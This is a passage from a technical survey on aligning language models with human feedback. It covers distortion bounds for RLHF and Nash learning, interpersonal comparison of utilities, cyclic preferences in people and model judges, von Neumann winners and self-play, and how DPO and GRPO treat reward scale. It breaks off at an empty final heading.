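If each person made several comparisons, a method might find the special response by looking for patterns in their answers. But Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies to any method that, like RLHF and Nash learning, gives little probability to a response that loses to every other one.

The proof that Nash learning achieves D takes only a few steps. Let u and v be one person's utilities for two responses. At β = 5, the shape of the logistic curve guarantees that

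P(first chosen over second) − 0.5 ≤ 1.25u − 0.493v.

Here 1.25 is the curve's steepest slope, and 0.493 is how far the curve rises above one half when the gap is 1. If we draw the first response from the Nash policy and the second from the policy with the highest average utility, then average both sides over people, the left side is at least zero because the Nash policy wins at least half the time. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most D = 1.25/0.493 ≈ 2.53 times the Nash policy's.

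### Why the choice of pairs matters

The exponential loss for RLHF can arise when the comparisons feature responses that the trained policy will rarely produce. Suppose β is 5 and there are three possible answers:

| Answer | Utility to 97% of people | Utility to 3% of people | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Plain | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |

In direct comparisons, the plain answer beats the niche one 71% of the time. But suppose the developers sample the excellent answer about 150 times as often as either of the others, so it appears in nearly every comparison. The niche answer beats the excellent one 3.6% of the time, because a few judges favor the niche answer, and the plain answer beats the excellent one 3.2% of the time. The reward model therefore scores the niche answer above the plain one.

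This mistake is harmless if the policy can give the excellent answer. But if the reference policy almost never gives it, the KL limit keeps it rare, and the policy has to choose between the other two. RLHF picks the niche answer, whose average utility is about 6.5 times lower than the plain answer's. With β = 10, a plain answer worth 0.1, and a niche answer that one person in 5,000 likes, the same construction gives a factor of 500. Nash learning avoids the mistake because it uses the direct comparison between the plain and niche answers.

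In the 2026 conference paper *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to this mismatch. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards before optimising the policy. If the compared responses come from the reference policy, this method's distortion grows only in proportion to β, the best possible rate. A developer who collects comparisons of responses from the model about to be trained meets this condition, but one who reuses a public dataset may not.

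Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed β, if developers can choose which responses to pair. They give the same warning about Chatbot Arena, which ranks models using a Bradley–Terry fit and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### Guarantees for groups

A policy with a high average utility can still serve some groups badly. A chatbot with user accounts can give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) uses this in groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), a method that trains one policy to take account of which groups a user belongs to. The groups can overlap, but developers must specify them in advance.

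GLHF keeps a candidate policy and a weight for each group. When a user arrives, it mixes the candidates for all of that user's groups. The user makes one comparison, and GLHF updates those candidates and their weights. With enough data, the distortion for every group is at most D, measured against the best single policy for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If members of a group share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

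The researchers tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They defined six overlapping groups, including the whole population and groups based on age, gender and coffee expertise. Each person in the training data contributed one simulated comparison, in which the coffee they had rated higher won. The highest distortion in any group averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning. Nash learning did worse than serving the coffees at random, which gave 1.12, because it improved the overall average while making several groups worse off. Error-free comparisons make D infinite, so the theory gives no guarantee here, but the results were similar with noisy comparisons at β = 4. The researchers chose the groups partly by using a separate sample of the ratings, and they deliberately included some with unusual tastes.

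### Do scores solve the problem?

To calculate average utility, Brodkey and colleagues had to treat one person's rating as equivalent to another's. Training on scores relies on the same assumption. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to people's utilities by least squares converges to the average utility of each response, even if the training data doesn't record who gave which score. In the 60–40 example, the model would correctly put B ahead by 2.8.

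That answer depends on the units. Dividing the minority's utilities by 10 is a positive affine transformation, so it would change none of their choices between lotteries. But they would now prefer B by only 1 unit, and A would be better on average by 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. Choosing between the two scales requires an interpersonal comparison of utility, a judgement about how much one person's gain matters relative to another's loss.

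Comparisons have this problem too. If β differs between people, we can't use their choices to separate β from the utility gap, just as when β differs between prompts. By giving everyone the same β, Gölz and colleagues assume that people who choose equally consistently have the same amount at stake.

The economist Kenneth Arrow held that comparisons of welfare between people are meaningless. His impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences and having no dictator. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way to avoid this result is to use richer information than separate rankings. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) lists several kinds of such information. Maximising average utility requires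 only a common unit across people. If one person adds 3 to all their scores, every response's average rises by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Distortion is a ratio, so it also requires a common zero.

Aouad and colleagues justify averaging with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If individuals and society both follow expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it leaves the choice of units open.

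### What normalising assumes

Developers can normalise everyone's scores to a common scale, but different methods make different assumptions about how much each person's preferences matter. The table applies three treatments to the utilities of A, B and C from the start of this section.

| Treatment | Assumption | A's average lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave scores unchanged | Everyone uses the same unit | −2.8 |
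| Stretch each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 | The gap between best and worst matters equally for everyone | +0.2 |
| Divide by each person's standard deviation | Everyone's utilities vary equally across the responses | +0.3 |

Both kinds of normalisation reverse the result, because they treat the minority's large differences as a scoring habit rather than a sign of strong feeling. If the minority do have more at stake, normalising discards the information scores were supposed to provide.

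Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, defend stretching scores to the range from 0 to 1. They prove that it is the only method that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's conditions for preferences over lotteries. Under this method, the ranking of two options can depend on which others are available. For example, suppose the developers add a terrible response that the majority value at −18 and the minority at 0. On the stretched scale, the majority's gap between A and B shrinks from 1 to 0.1, and B now leads A by 0.94 to 0.60.

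Ratings are also hard to average because most people rate only some of the responses. A generous judge who rates A but not B raises A's average. *How should we aggregate ratings?* (2024) proves that, under its model of personal rating scales, plain averages don't converge to the true quality of the items. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that people given the same scale may still use it differently, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't necessarily fix this. Prices, like those Whitfill and Slocum collected, have a common unit, but a dollar is worth more to a poorer person. Low-income students might offer little for information about the Pell Grant even though they need it most.

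Normalising people's scores doesn't always change the result. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected people's scores from 1 to 100 for answers from various language models. The models ranked in the same order on raw and normalised scores.

Scores also give people a reason to exaggerate. In an essay excerpted in *comparing utilities*, Abram Demski considers a group that adds up utilities its members report on a fixed scale. He believes that the best strategy in the extreme is to give the top score to everything above a chosen threshold and zero to the rest. Dividing by the variance removes the advantage of exaggerating if everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is, though Demski notes that people are far from agreeing in practice. A judge who uses the threshold strategy reports only which responses are acceptable, not how much better one acceptable response is than another.

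## What should an agent aim for when no utility function fits the comparisons?

Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function fits these preferences, so the agent has no utility to maximize. A Bradley–Terry fit would still produce scores, but their order would depend on which pairs people had compared. The agent can instead aim to win comparisons, which doesn't require a utility function.

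### Do people have cyclic preferences?

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to produce cycles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards gave the prizes in dollars but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small differences in chance between neighbours and take the larger prize, but to notice the large difference between a and e and take the better chance. An employer's choices can form a similar cycle if they hire the more experienced of two candidates when their intelligence test scores are within three points, and the more intelligent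 one otherwise.

Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test. The eight whose choices showed signs of the pattern returned for five weekly sessions and chose between the options in each of the ten pairs 20 times. Six of them had cycles in their majority choices. One chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Another described the rule accurately in an interview. When asked whether the rule could lead to intransitive choices, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

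Tversky selected these students for the pattern, so the experiment doesn't show how common cycles are. He counted five of the eight as significantly intransitive, but *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that Iverson and Falmagne found an error in his statistical test in 1985 and could confirm only one of the five. With more accurate methods, the number is now three.

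A more basic objection is that a person's ranking may change from day to day without ever being cyclic. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober) describes a supervisor who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she is teaching. From nearest to farthest, the order is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each.

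Any ranking of three options agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so if a person only switches between rankings, the three choice frequencies can't add up to more than 2. The supervisor's add up to exactly 2. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed many earlier studies of people and animals and found that choices exceeded this limit no more often than chance would explain. The student's frequencies for a over c, c over e and e over a add up to 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.85 = 2.15, but each comes from only 20 choices. In the replications that Ranyard and colleagues review, the choices of about a quarter of participants were strong evidence that they weren't just switching between rankings.

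Response times provide further evidence. Mistakes are most common in close decisions, which tend to be slow, so cycles that come from mistakes should include some slow choices. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, checked for this pattern in two existing datasets. Participants' majority choices formed cycles in 21% of possible cases in the first dataset and 15% in the second. All the choices were fast in 54% of the cycles in the first dataset and 90% of those in the second.

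The supervisor may decide quickly every day, so this simple check would also count her, but the paper's main test would not. That test requires A to be ahead at every deadline. She chooses B over A only on Wednesdays, when B is the closest place and A the farthest, so this should be her quickest choice, and B would be ahead at the shortest deadlines. Some cycles passed the main test, so neither noise nor shifting rankings can explain all of them.

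Cycles can also appear in a group whose members all have consistent preferences. If three people each hold one of the supervisor's three rankings, their votes produce the same two-thirds majorities. Developers who pool judgments from many people therefore have to allow for cycles, even if psychologists conclude that individuals' preferences are consistent. However, cycles had only a small effect in the Chatbot Arena votes that *Attention Limited Reward Learning* analysed.

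### Do model judges have cyclic preferences?

Developers increasingly use language models as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two such judges compare three language models' answers to the same instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were cyclic on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were cyclic on 21% to 23%, only slightly below the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each of the three comparisons.

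The researchers showed GPT-4-Turbo each pair of answers in both orders, because model judges often favour an answer for its position. When they averaged its verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. This supports using the averaged verdicts for a leaderboard, but it is weaker evidence that the judge is suitable for training, where the policy learns from verdicts on individual prompts. As training improves a policy, its responses to a prompt may also become closer in quality, and GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when comparing responses of similar quality.

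Both judges are old models, and newer ones may do better, but *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes cycles as a pervasive problem with model judges. Rewording the instructions may not fix this, since *ELSPR* (2025) reports that an earlier attempt with six prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

### Comparisons as a game

Paul Christiano's Arbital essay *Optimizing with comparisons* proposes a target that doesn't require transitive preferences. Christiano finds it hard to rate an action from 0 to 1, because the right rating depends on what the system can do and what else it could have done. Ratings also have to be sensitive enough to reward small improvements, yet consistent from one action to the next. Comparing two actions is easier. Let C(a, a′) be a number from −1 to 1 that is positive when a is better than a′, with C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a).

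Christiano treats C as the payoff in a two-player game. One player picks a, the other picks a′, and the first gains C(a, a′) while the second loses the same amount. A single model can play both sides. Each training step samples two actions from the model and adjusts it to make the first do better against the second, treating the second as fixed. If this process converges, it converges to a minimax equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy.

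When C(a, a′) = V(a) − V(a′) for some utility function V, the opponent's choice only subtracts a number that the first player can't affect. The best strategy is then to maximise V, so the game includes ordinary utility maximisation as a special case.

If judges report only which action is better, C is always 1 or −1 and does not reflect how strong their preferences are. Christiano still considers the equilibrium "perfectly fine" for most of the applications he has in mind. If the equilibrium strategy sometimes takes action x, no other action y reliably outperforms x, because for every y there is some plausible opponent z against which x does better. Averaged over the equilibrium's own actions, x also does at least as well as y. He thinks this equilibrium is the only target that could make sense when preferences come as comparisons, but says that even it may not make sense.

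The guarantee covers how often an action wins, but not how much its losses matter. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, the equilibrium choice is the model that improves the style of two answers rather than the one that corrects a critical medical error.

### The von Neumann winner

When the payoff is the probability of being preferred, the equilibrium strategy is a von Neumann winner. This is a policy π\* for which

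P(π\* preferred to π) ≥ 1/2 for every policy π.

If the agent may randomise, there is always a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees this because the two players have the same options, so neither can have an advantage.

Suppose judges choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 70%, and C over A 60%. Let the policy give the three responses with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C. It must break even against each response:

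- Against A, it gains 0.1 whenever it plays C and loses 0.4 whenever it plays B, so 0.1 p_C = 0.4 p_B.
- Against B, it gains 0.4 with A and loses 0.2 with C, so 0.4 p_A = 0.2 p_C.
- Against C, it gains 0.2 with B and loses 0.1 with A, so 0.2 p_B = 0.1 p_A.

The solution is 2/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 4/7 for C. If all three majorities were the same size, each response would get a third.

C gets the most probability because it is the only response that beats A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would rank A first, since A wins 65% of its comparisons and C wins 45%. But a policy that always gave A would lose to C 60% of the time. Randomising avoids this, but each user still sees a single response, and most judges would prefer some other response to it.

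Wang and colleagues cite a result that only the von Neumann winner satisfies two consistency conditions. The first is that if two groups of judges have the same winner, the combined group has that winner too. The second is that adding copies of one response doesn't change the probabilities the winner gives to the other responses, which is useful for language models because many of their possible responses are nearly identical.

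### Finding the winner in a task with several steps

For longer tasks, Wang and colleagues turn the search for a von Neumann winner into a game between two agents, each in its own copy of the environment. Neither agent can see or affect the other's copy. When both have finished, a judge compares their trajectories, and the first agent's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its trajectory. Proposition 11 shows that at an equilibrium of this game, both agents' policies are von Neumann winners of the original task.

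If judges look only at how each episode ends, the agents can use existing algorithms for environments whose rewards change unpredictably between episodes. After each episode, the preferred agent receives a reward of 1 and the other receives 0, so each agent's rewards change as its opponent improves. Theorem 12 bounds the number of episodes needed to reach a given error. If the algorithm's regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes, halving the permitted error requires four times as many episodes.

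People must judge every episode, so their work grows with the length of training. The preference-to-reward interface avoids this by predicting many of the labels, but it needs a utility function and a known link between utilities and preferences.

### Self-play

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that one agent is enough. If two agents start with the same policy and use the same learning algorithm, the symmetry of the game means they always make the same update. The second agent is therefore redundant. Their method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), works as follows:

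1. Keep a queue of the agent's most recent trajectories, typically 10 to 100.
2. Generate a new trajectory with the current policy.
3. Compare it with every trajectory in the queue, and use its win rate as its reward.
4. Divide that reward equally among the steps, and update the policy with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO.
5. Add the new trajectory to the queue, remove the oldest, and repeat.

Theorem 2.3 shows that, in an idealised version of the method, the average of all the policies produced during training approaches a von Neumann winner. It does so faster if one policy clearly beats all the others. The latest policy may keep moving. In the cycle above, C is the best reply to a policy that mostly gives A, so the policy shifts towards C, then towards B, then back to A.

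In a test with three options and three groups of simulated judges, SPO found the winner almost exactly, while a policy trained on a reward model usually settled on a single option. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a flat surface, and the judge preferred each direction to the one behind it, all the way round the circle. The judge also preferred the robot to end up farther from the centre. The robot learned to move in full circles. When preferences came from a true reward, SPO needed no more data than training with a reward model, and sometimes less. But when the researchers flipped some labels at random, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks, because it had no reward model to average out the errors. None of these experiments involved language models.

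### Nash learning for language models

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to language models. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how often people would prefer the first. This model can represent cyclic preferences. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its predictions don't depend on how often each pair appeared in training, whereas a reward model's scores do when preferences are cyclic.

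They also add a KL penalty for each player, so the target is the equilibrium of the penalised game. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps for each prompt. Here η is the size of the update, and the dependence on x is left out:

1. Form an opponent by mixing the current policy π with the reference policy: π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ηλ) · π₀(y)^(ηλ).
2. Find the probability w(y) that each response y beats a response drawn from π_mix.
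3. Set the new policy to π_new(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η w(y)).

The pull towards π₀ stops the policy from circling. Theorem 1 shows that if η shrinks at the right rate, the policy after T updates is within a KL divergence of 8/(λ²(T + 1)) of the equilibrium. This guarantee covers the latest policy, so developers don't have to store and average old copies of a large model. The bound is weak when the penalty is light. With λ = 0.1, it takes about 8,000 updates to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1. The theorem also assumes exact updates to the probability of every response.

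The version for language models samples one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, then uses the predicted preference, minus the penalty, as the reward. Munos and colleagues tested it on summarising Reddit posts, with a larger language model as the judge. The best of six mixtures, with a weight of one-eighth on the reference policy, beat ordinary RLHF in 60% of comparisons. Pure self-play won 49%, and a policy trained only to beat the reference model won 15%. They caution that this is not a fair comparison of Nash learning and RLHF, because one used a preference model and the other a reward model, and the two models may have differed in quality.

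They also argue that the equilibrium represents a varied population better. In their example, which has no KL penalty, three groups of people have preferences that form a cycle. If the groups are almost equal in size, a small change in their proportions makes RLHF switch from always giving one response to always giving another, while the equilibrium changes only slightly. With a KL penalty, RLHF would also give similar probabilities to responses with nearly equal scores, provided the reference policy did. A better argument for Nash learning under disagreement is its distortion bound, which Gölz and colleagues proved no method can beat when each person makes one comparison.

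Later work addresses training stability. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies policies whose response probabilities depend on shared parameters, as in a neural network, instead of being adjusted separately. It proves that a simple form of self-play, equivalent to running IPO on fresh responses, converges with high probability, but it also identifies a possible source of instability. Its remedy, Nash Prox, applies self-play to a series of more stable problems. The paper also reports using Nash Prox to train language models.

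### Winning more often can mean doing worse

Suppose a utility function does exist, and judges follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. An agent can choose an outcome worth 1 for certain, or a gamble with a 60% chance of an outcome worth 4 and a 40% chance of one worth −10. If judges compare the outcomes after the event, the gamble wins with probability

0.6 × σ(4 − 1) + 0.4 × σ(−10 − 1) = 0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.00002 = 0.57.

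The gamble is therefore the von Neumann winner, but its expected utility is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6, so an agent that maximised utility would take the sure outcome. Lowering the bad outcome's utility to −1,000 would barely change the win rate, because the gamble already loses nearly every comparison in which the bad outcome occurs.

A correct reward model fitted to the three outcomes would choose the sure one, and it wouldn't need to score the bad outcome precisely. The sure outcome scores higher than the gamble's average as long as the bad outcome is at least 4.5 points below the sure one, which corresponds to judges preferring the sure outcome about 99% of the time. If regularisation shrank that gap to 4 points and left the other scores unchanged, the reward model would choose the gamble too.

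The conflict arises because judges see the result of the gamble rather than its risks. If they compared the gamble itself with the sure outcome and judged each by its expected utility, they would choose the sure outcome σ(2.6) = 93% of the time.

Judging by results can create a cycle where none existed. Munos and colleagues give an example equivalent to three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes: 2, 4 and 9 in the first, 1, 6 and 8 in the second, and 3, 5 and 7 in the third. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. All three have an average prize of 5. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, offered people lotteries inspired by this kind of paradox and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference.

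Swamy and colleagues state that if a reward function explains the preferences, the von Neumann winner is the best policy for that reward. The gamble shows that this needs a further condition, and Wang and colleagues supply one, a deterministic environment. The agent can then produce the highest-utility trajectory every time, and that trajectory beats every other.

A language model that could give any response to any prompt would meet this condition. In practice, training can't set the probability of each response separately. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses worth 0, 0.69 and 2.20, where the policy must give the worst response twice as often as the best. Mixing those two gives an average of 0.73, slightly more than the 0.69 from always giving the middle response. But the middle response beats the mixture 50.5% of the time. The difference is tiny here, but it could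 be large if the worst response did serious harm.

### Which preferences allow a best policy?

The von Neumann winner is defined by averaging comparisons between outcomes. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, start instead with preferences between probability distributions over trajectories, so a judge can object to a risk directly. They call a policy optimal if no other policy is preferred to it at any point the agent might reach.

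A complete, transitive ranking of the distributions isn't enough to guarantee such a policy. In a simplified version of their counterexample, a coin toss is followed by a chance to press a button. Before the toss, plans rank higher the less often they press the button, so the best plan is never to press. After the coin lands heads, pressing ranks higher than not pressing, so no policy is optimal at both points.

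The missing condition is consistency, which requires that if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble between B and C is at least as good as a gamble between A and C with the same odds. By Theorem 15, a complete, transitive and consistent ranking always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. The agent can find it by working backwards from the end of the task, choosing the best action at each point given what it will do later.

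Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires more than this for a reward function to represent the ranking, so some goals have a best policy but no reward function. One example is a strict priority, such as choosing the safest plan and using helpfulness only to break ties. A reward function would have to set a rate at which enough helpfulness outweighs a little safety, but under a strict priority no amount of helpfulness does. Another example is a rule that ranks any plan with a chance of disaster below every plan without one, and ranks risky plans only by how likely disaster is.

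These results assume that the agent can tell its situations apart. If it can't, an optimal policy exists only when a single action is best in all the situations that look the same to it. In Zhao and colleagues' examples, no single action is best for all the prompts that shared a strategy, so the agent has to compromise.

### Preferences, utilities or neither

How an agent should handle cyclic preferences depends partly on whether preferences or utilities are more fundamental. On one view, preferences are more fundamental and a utility function only summarises them, so when no function fits, the agent hasn't missed anything and should work with the preferences as they are. This view is easier to hold if cyclic preferences can be reasonable. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) argues that they can be, and that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases.

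Someone who holds this view doesn't have to accept the gamble with the 40% chance of −10. They can argue that the relevant preferences are between the gamble and the sure outcome, and that judges who understood the risk would choose the sure outcome. But developers would then have to collect comparisons between gambles or whole policies, while most datasets contain comparisons between single responses.

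On another view, outcomes are good or bad to some degree whatever anyone chooses, and comparisons are imperfect evidence of how good they are, so a cycle contains at least one mistake. The traditional argument is that a person with cyclic preferences would pay a little each time to exchange C for B, B for A, and A for C, ending up with the original item and less money. Tversky's students seem to have shared the ideal of consistency, since they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive. But the cycle alone doesn't show which choice was the mistake, so developers need other evidence, such as the expected values in Tversky's table or judgements of how much each difference matters.

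The second view also applies to cycles that come from disagreement. When three groups want different things, their pooled comparisons can form a cycle even though nobody has made a mistake, and average utility can still rank the options. Averaging utilities requires a common unit for people's gains and losses, which a von Neumann winner doesn't need. The von Neumann winner is a reasonable target for a developer who has only pooled comparisons and no reason to think the stakes differ much. It is a poor target when a rare outcome could be disastrous, because a disaster counts as just one lost comparison.

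*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects both targets. It argues that preferences don't fully capture people's values, and that some values may be impossible to place on one scale. It proposes that an AI system follow standards suited to its social role, such as those for a general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects agree on those standards. This would explain why an assistant shouldn't give dangerous medical advice even if most judges liked the answer. But developers would still have to train the agent to meet the standards, using either preference feedback or utility feedback.

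## Does the training algorithm keep the information that the signal carries?

Even if the data identify every utility gap, the trained policy reflects those gaps only if the training algorithm uses them. Reward maximisation under a KL penalty and DPO both do. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, removes the scale of the rewards on each prompt, which can reduce utility feedback to something close to preference feedback.

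### The best policy under a KL penalty

On a single prompt, training with a KL penalty maximises

V(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y) − λ KL(π ‖ π₀).

The best policy, π\*, is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ), as the first section stated without proof. To prove it, write the reward in terms of π\* and the normalising sum Z(x), as DPO does:

r(x, y) = λ log[π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + λ log Z(x).

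If we substitute this into V(π), the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

V(π) = λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π\* is the unique best policy.

Adding an offset b(x) to every reward multiplies each exp(r/λ) and Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy doesn't change. Rescaling the rewards does change the policy. For example, with λ = 1 and two responses that are equally likely under π₀, doubling the reward gap from 1 to 2 raises the better response's probability from 73% to 88%.

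An algorithm that rescales rewards separately for each prompt changes how far the policy moves on each one. It also loses the shared unit of reward needed to rank policies correctly.

### DPO and its implicit reward

DPO treats λ log(π/π₀) as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for every reward function, some policy has an implicit reward of this form that differs from it only by an offset for each prompt. Two rewards that differ in this way produce the same choices and the same best policy, so the form doesn't limit which choices or best policies DPO can represent.

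The implicit reward also preserves the gaps, because DPO fits them to the log-odds of the judges' choices. In the example with λ = 1, the policy therefore produces the better response as often as the judges chose it. A smaller λ exaggerates the judges' preference, so at λ = 0.1, a response that 73% of judges choose gets more than 99.9% of the probability. DPO passes on whatever the choice frequencies imply about the strength of a preference, even when that is misleading.

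### How GRPO removes the scale

PPO usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to avoid the cost of the critic. For each prompt, the model samples a group of G responses, and each response gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

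Suppose four responses to a prompt have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Rewards of 100, 0, 0 and 0 give the same advantages, so training gives no extra weight to a prompt where a hundred times as much reward is at stake.

Subtracting the group mean is harmless here. Adding a constant to every advantage doesn't change the average update, because the added term is that constant times the gradient of the total probability, which is always one. The group mean includes the response's own reward, which multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G, but this factor is the same for every prompt.

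GRPO's division removes the scale of the scores. In the earlier example of a hospital and a publisher, scores, unlike comparisons, could show whether a medical correction mattered more than a better letter, but GRPO would divide that difference out.

GRPO keeps even less information about the rewards when each group has only two responses. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that the better response then always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1. The algorithm therefore uses only the order of the two rewards, which is the same information a pairwise comparison would give.

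They also work out where training settles when a question has two possible answers with fixed rewards. If the reference policy gives the answers equal probability and λ = 1, the better answer ends up with 71% of the probability in groups of two and 85% in very large groups, however large the gap between the rewards. These figures depend partly on GRPO's KL penalty, which differs slightly from the usual one. At λ = 0.04, the default in a popular training library when they wrote, the share in groups of two is 98%. With the same λ and a reward gap of 0.01, ordinary KL-penalised training would give the better answer only 56%.

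If the rewards are noisy, the algorithm recovers some information about the size of the gap, because noise reverses the sign of a wide gap less often than that of a narrow one. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO has essentially the same objective as RLHF if it uses the usual KL penalty and doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

Larger groups preserve the relative sizes of reward gaps within a group, but how strongly training reinforces a response still depends on which other responses the model sampled. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) gives an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. The advantages of the first two responses differ by 2 in a group of just those two, and by about 0.9 in a group of all four. Under DPO, the margin between two responses doesn't depend on the others.

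### The case for dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed removing the division by the standard deviation of rewards. If a model answers a right-or-wrong question correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of its rewards is √(p(1 − p)), which is smallest for very easy or very hard questions. Dividing by it gives those questions extra weight.

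The extra weight changes the objective. In large groups, dividing the gradient of a question's success rate p by √(p(1 − p)) gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO raises the average of that function instead of the average success rate. Raising one question's success rate from 98% to 100% increases the function by 0.28, while raising another's from 50% to 60% increases it by only 0.20, although the second gain in success rate is five times as large.

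Liu and colleagues also removed the division by response length, which had penalized long wrong answers less per word. They called the result Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, its accuracy was similar to GRPO's, but responses no longer grew unchecked and wrong answers became much shorter. Removing the division by length probably explains the shorter answers. Because the researchers made both changes together, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of removing the division by the standard deviation.

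Later tests that varied the scaling found little difference. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on a reasoning model, found no significant difference in performance or response length between scaling by group, scaling by minibatch and no scaling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found scaling across the whole batch marginally better. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model reached 52.6% accuracy with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs without either division. The difference was no larger than the variation between runs.

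Math problems are a weak test of whether the scale of the reward matters, because a correct answer usually earns the same reward on every question. A fair test would need prompts with very different stakes.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch preserves such differences. If the two groups in the earlier example formed one batch, their best responses would get advantages of 0.024 and 2.4, which keeps the ratio of 100. *SeeUPO* (2026) proves that a scale shared by the whole batch leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whereas scales that vary between prompts break its convergence guarantee. With batch scaling, however, a few high-stakes prompts can dominate an update, so the developer must be confident in the scores for those prompts.

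Some developers drop the division by the standard deviation because it amplifies noise when the scores in a group are nearly equal. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts at a task score 0.99 and one scores 1. GRPO gives the best attempt an advantage of 3.87, the same as if it had succeeded and the others had failed completely. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, drops the division for this reason and because its scores already run from 0 to 1. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, also drop it when they train models on writing and other open-ended tasks. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, note that another method, DAPO, discards groups whose standard deviation is zero, because they contain nothing to learn from.

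### A defence of the division

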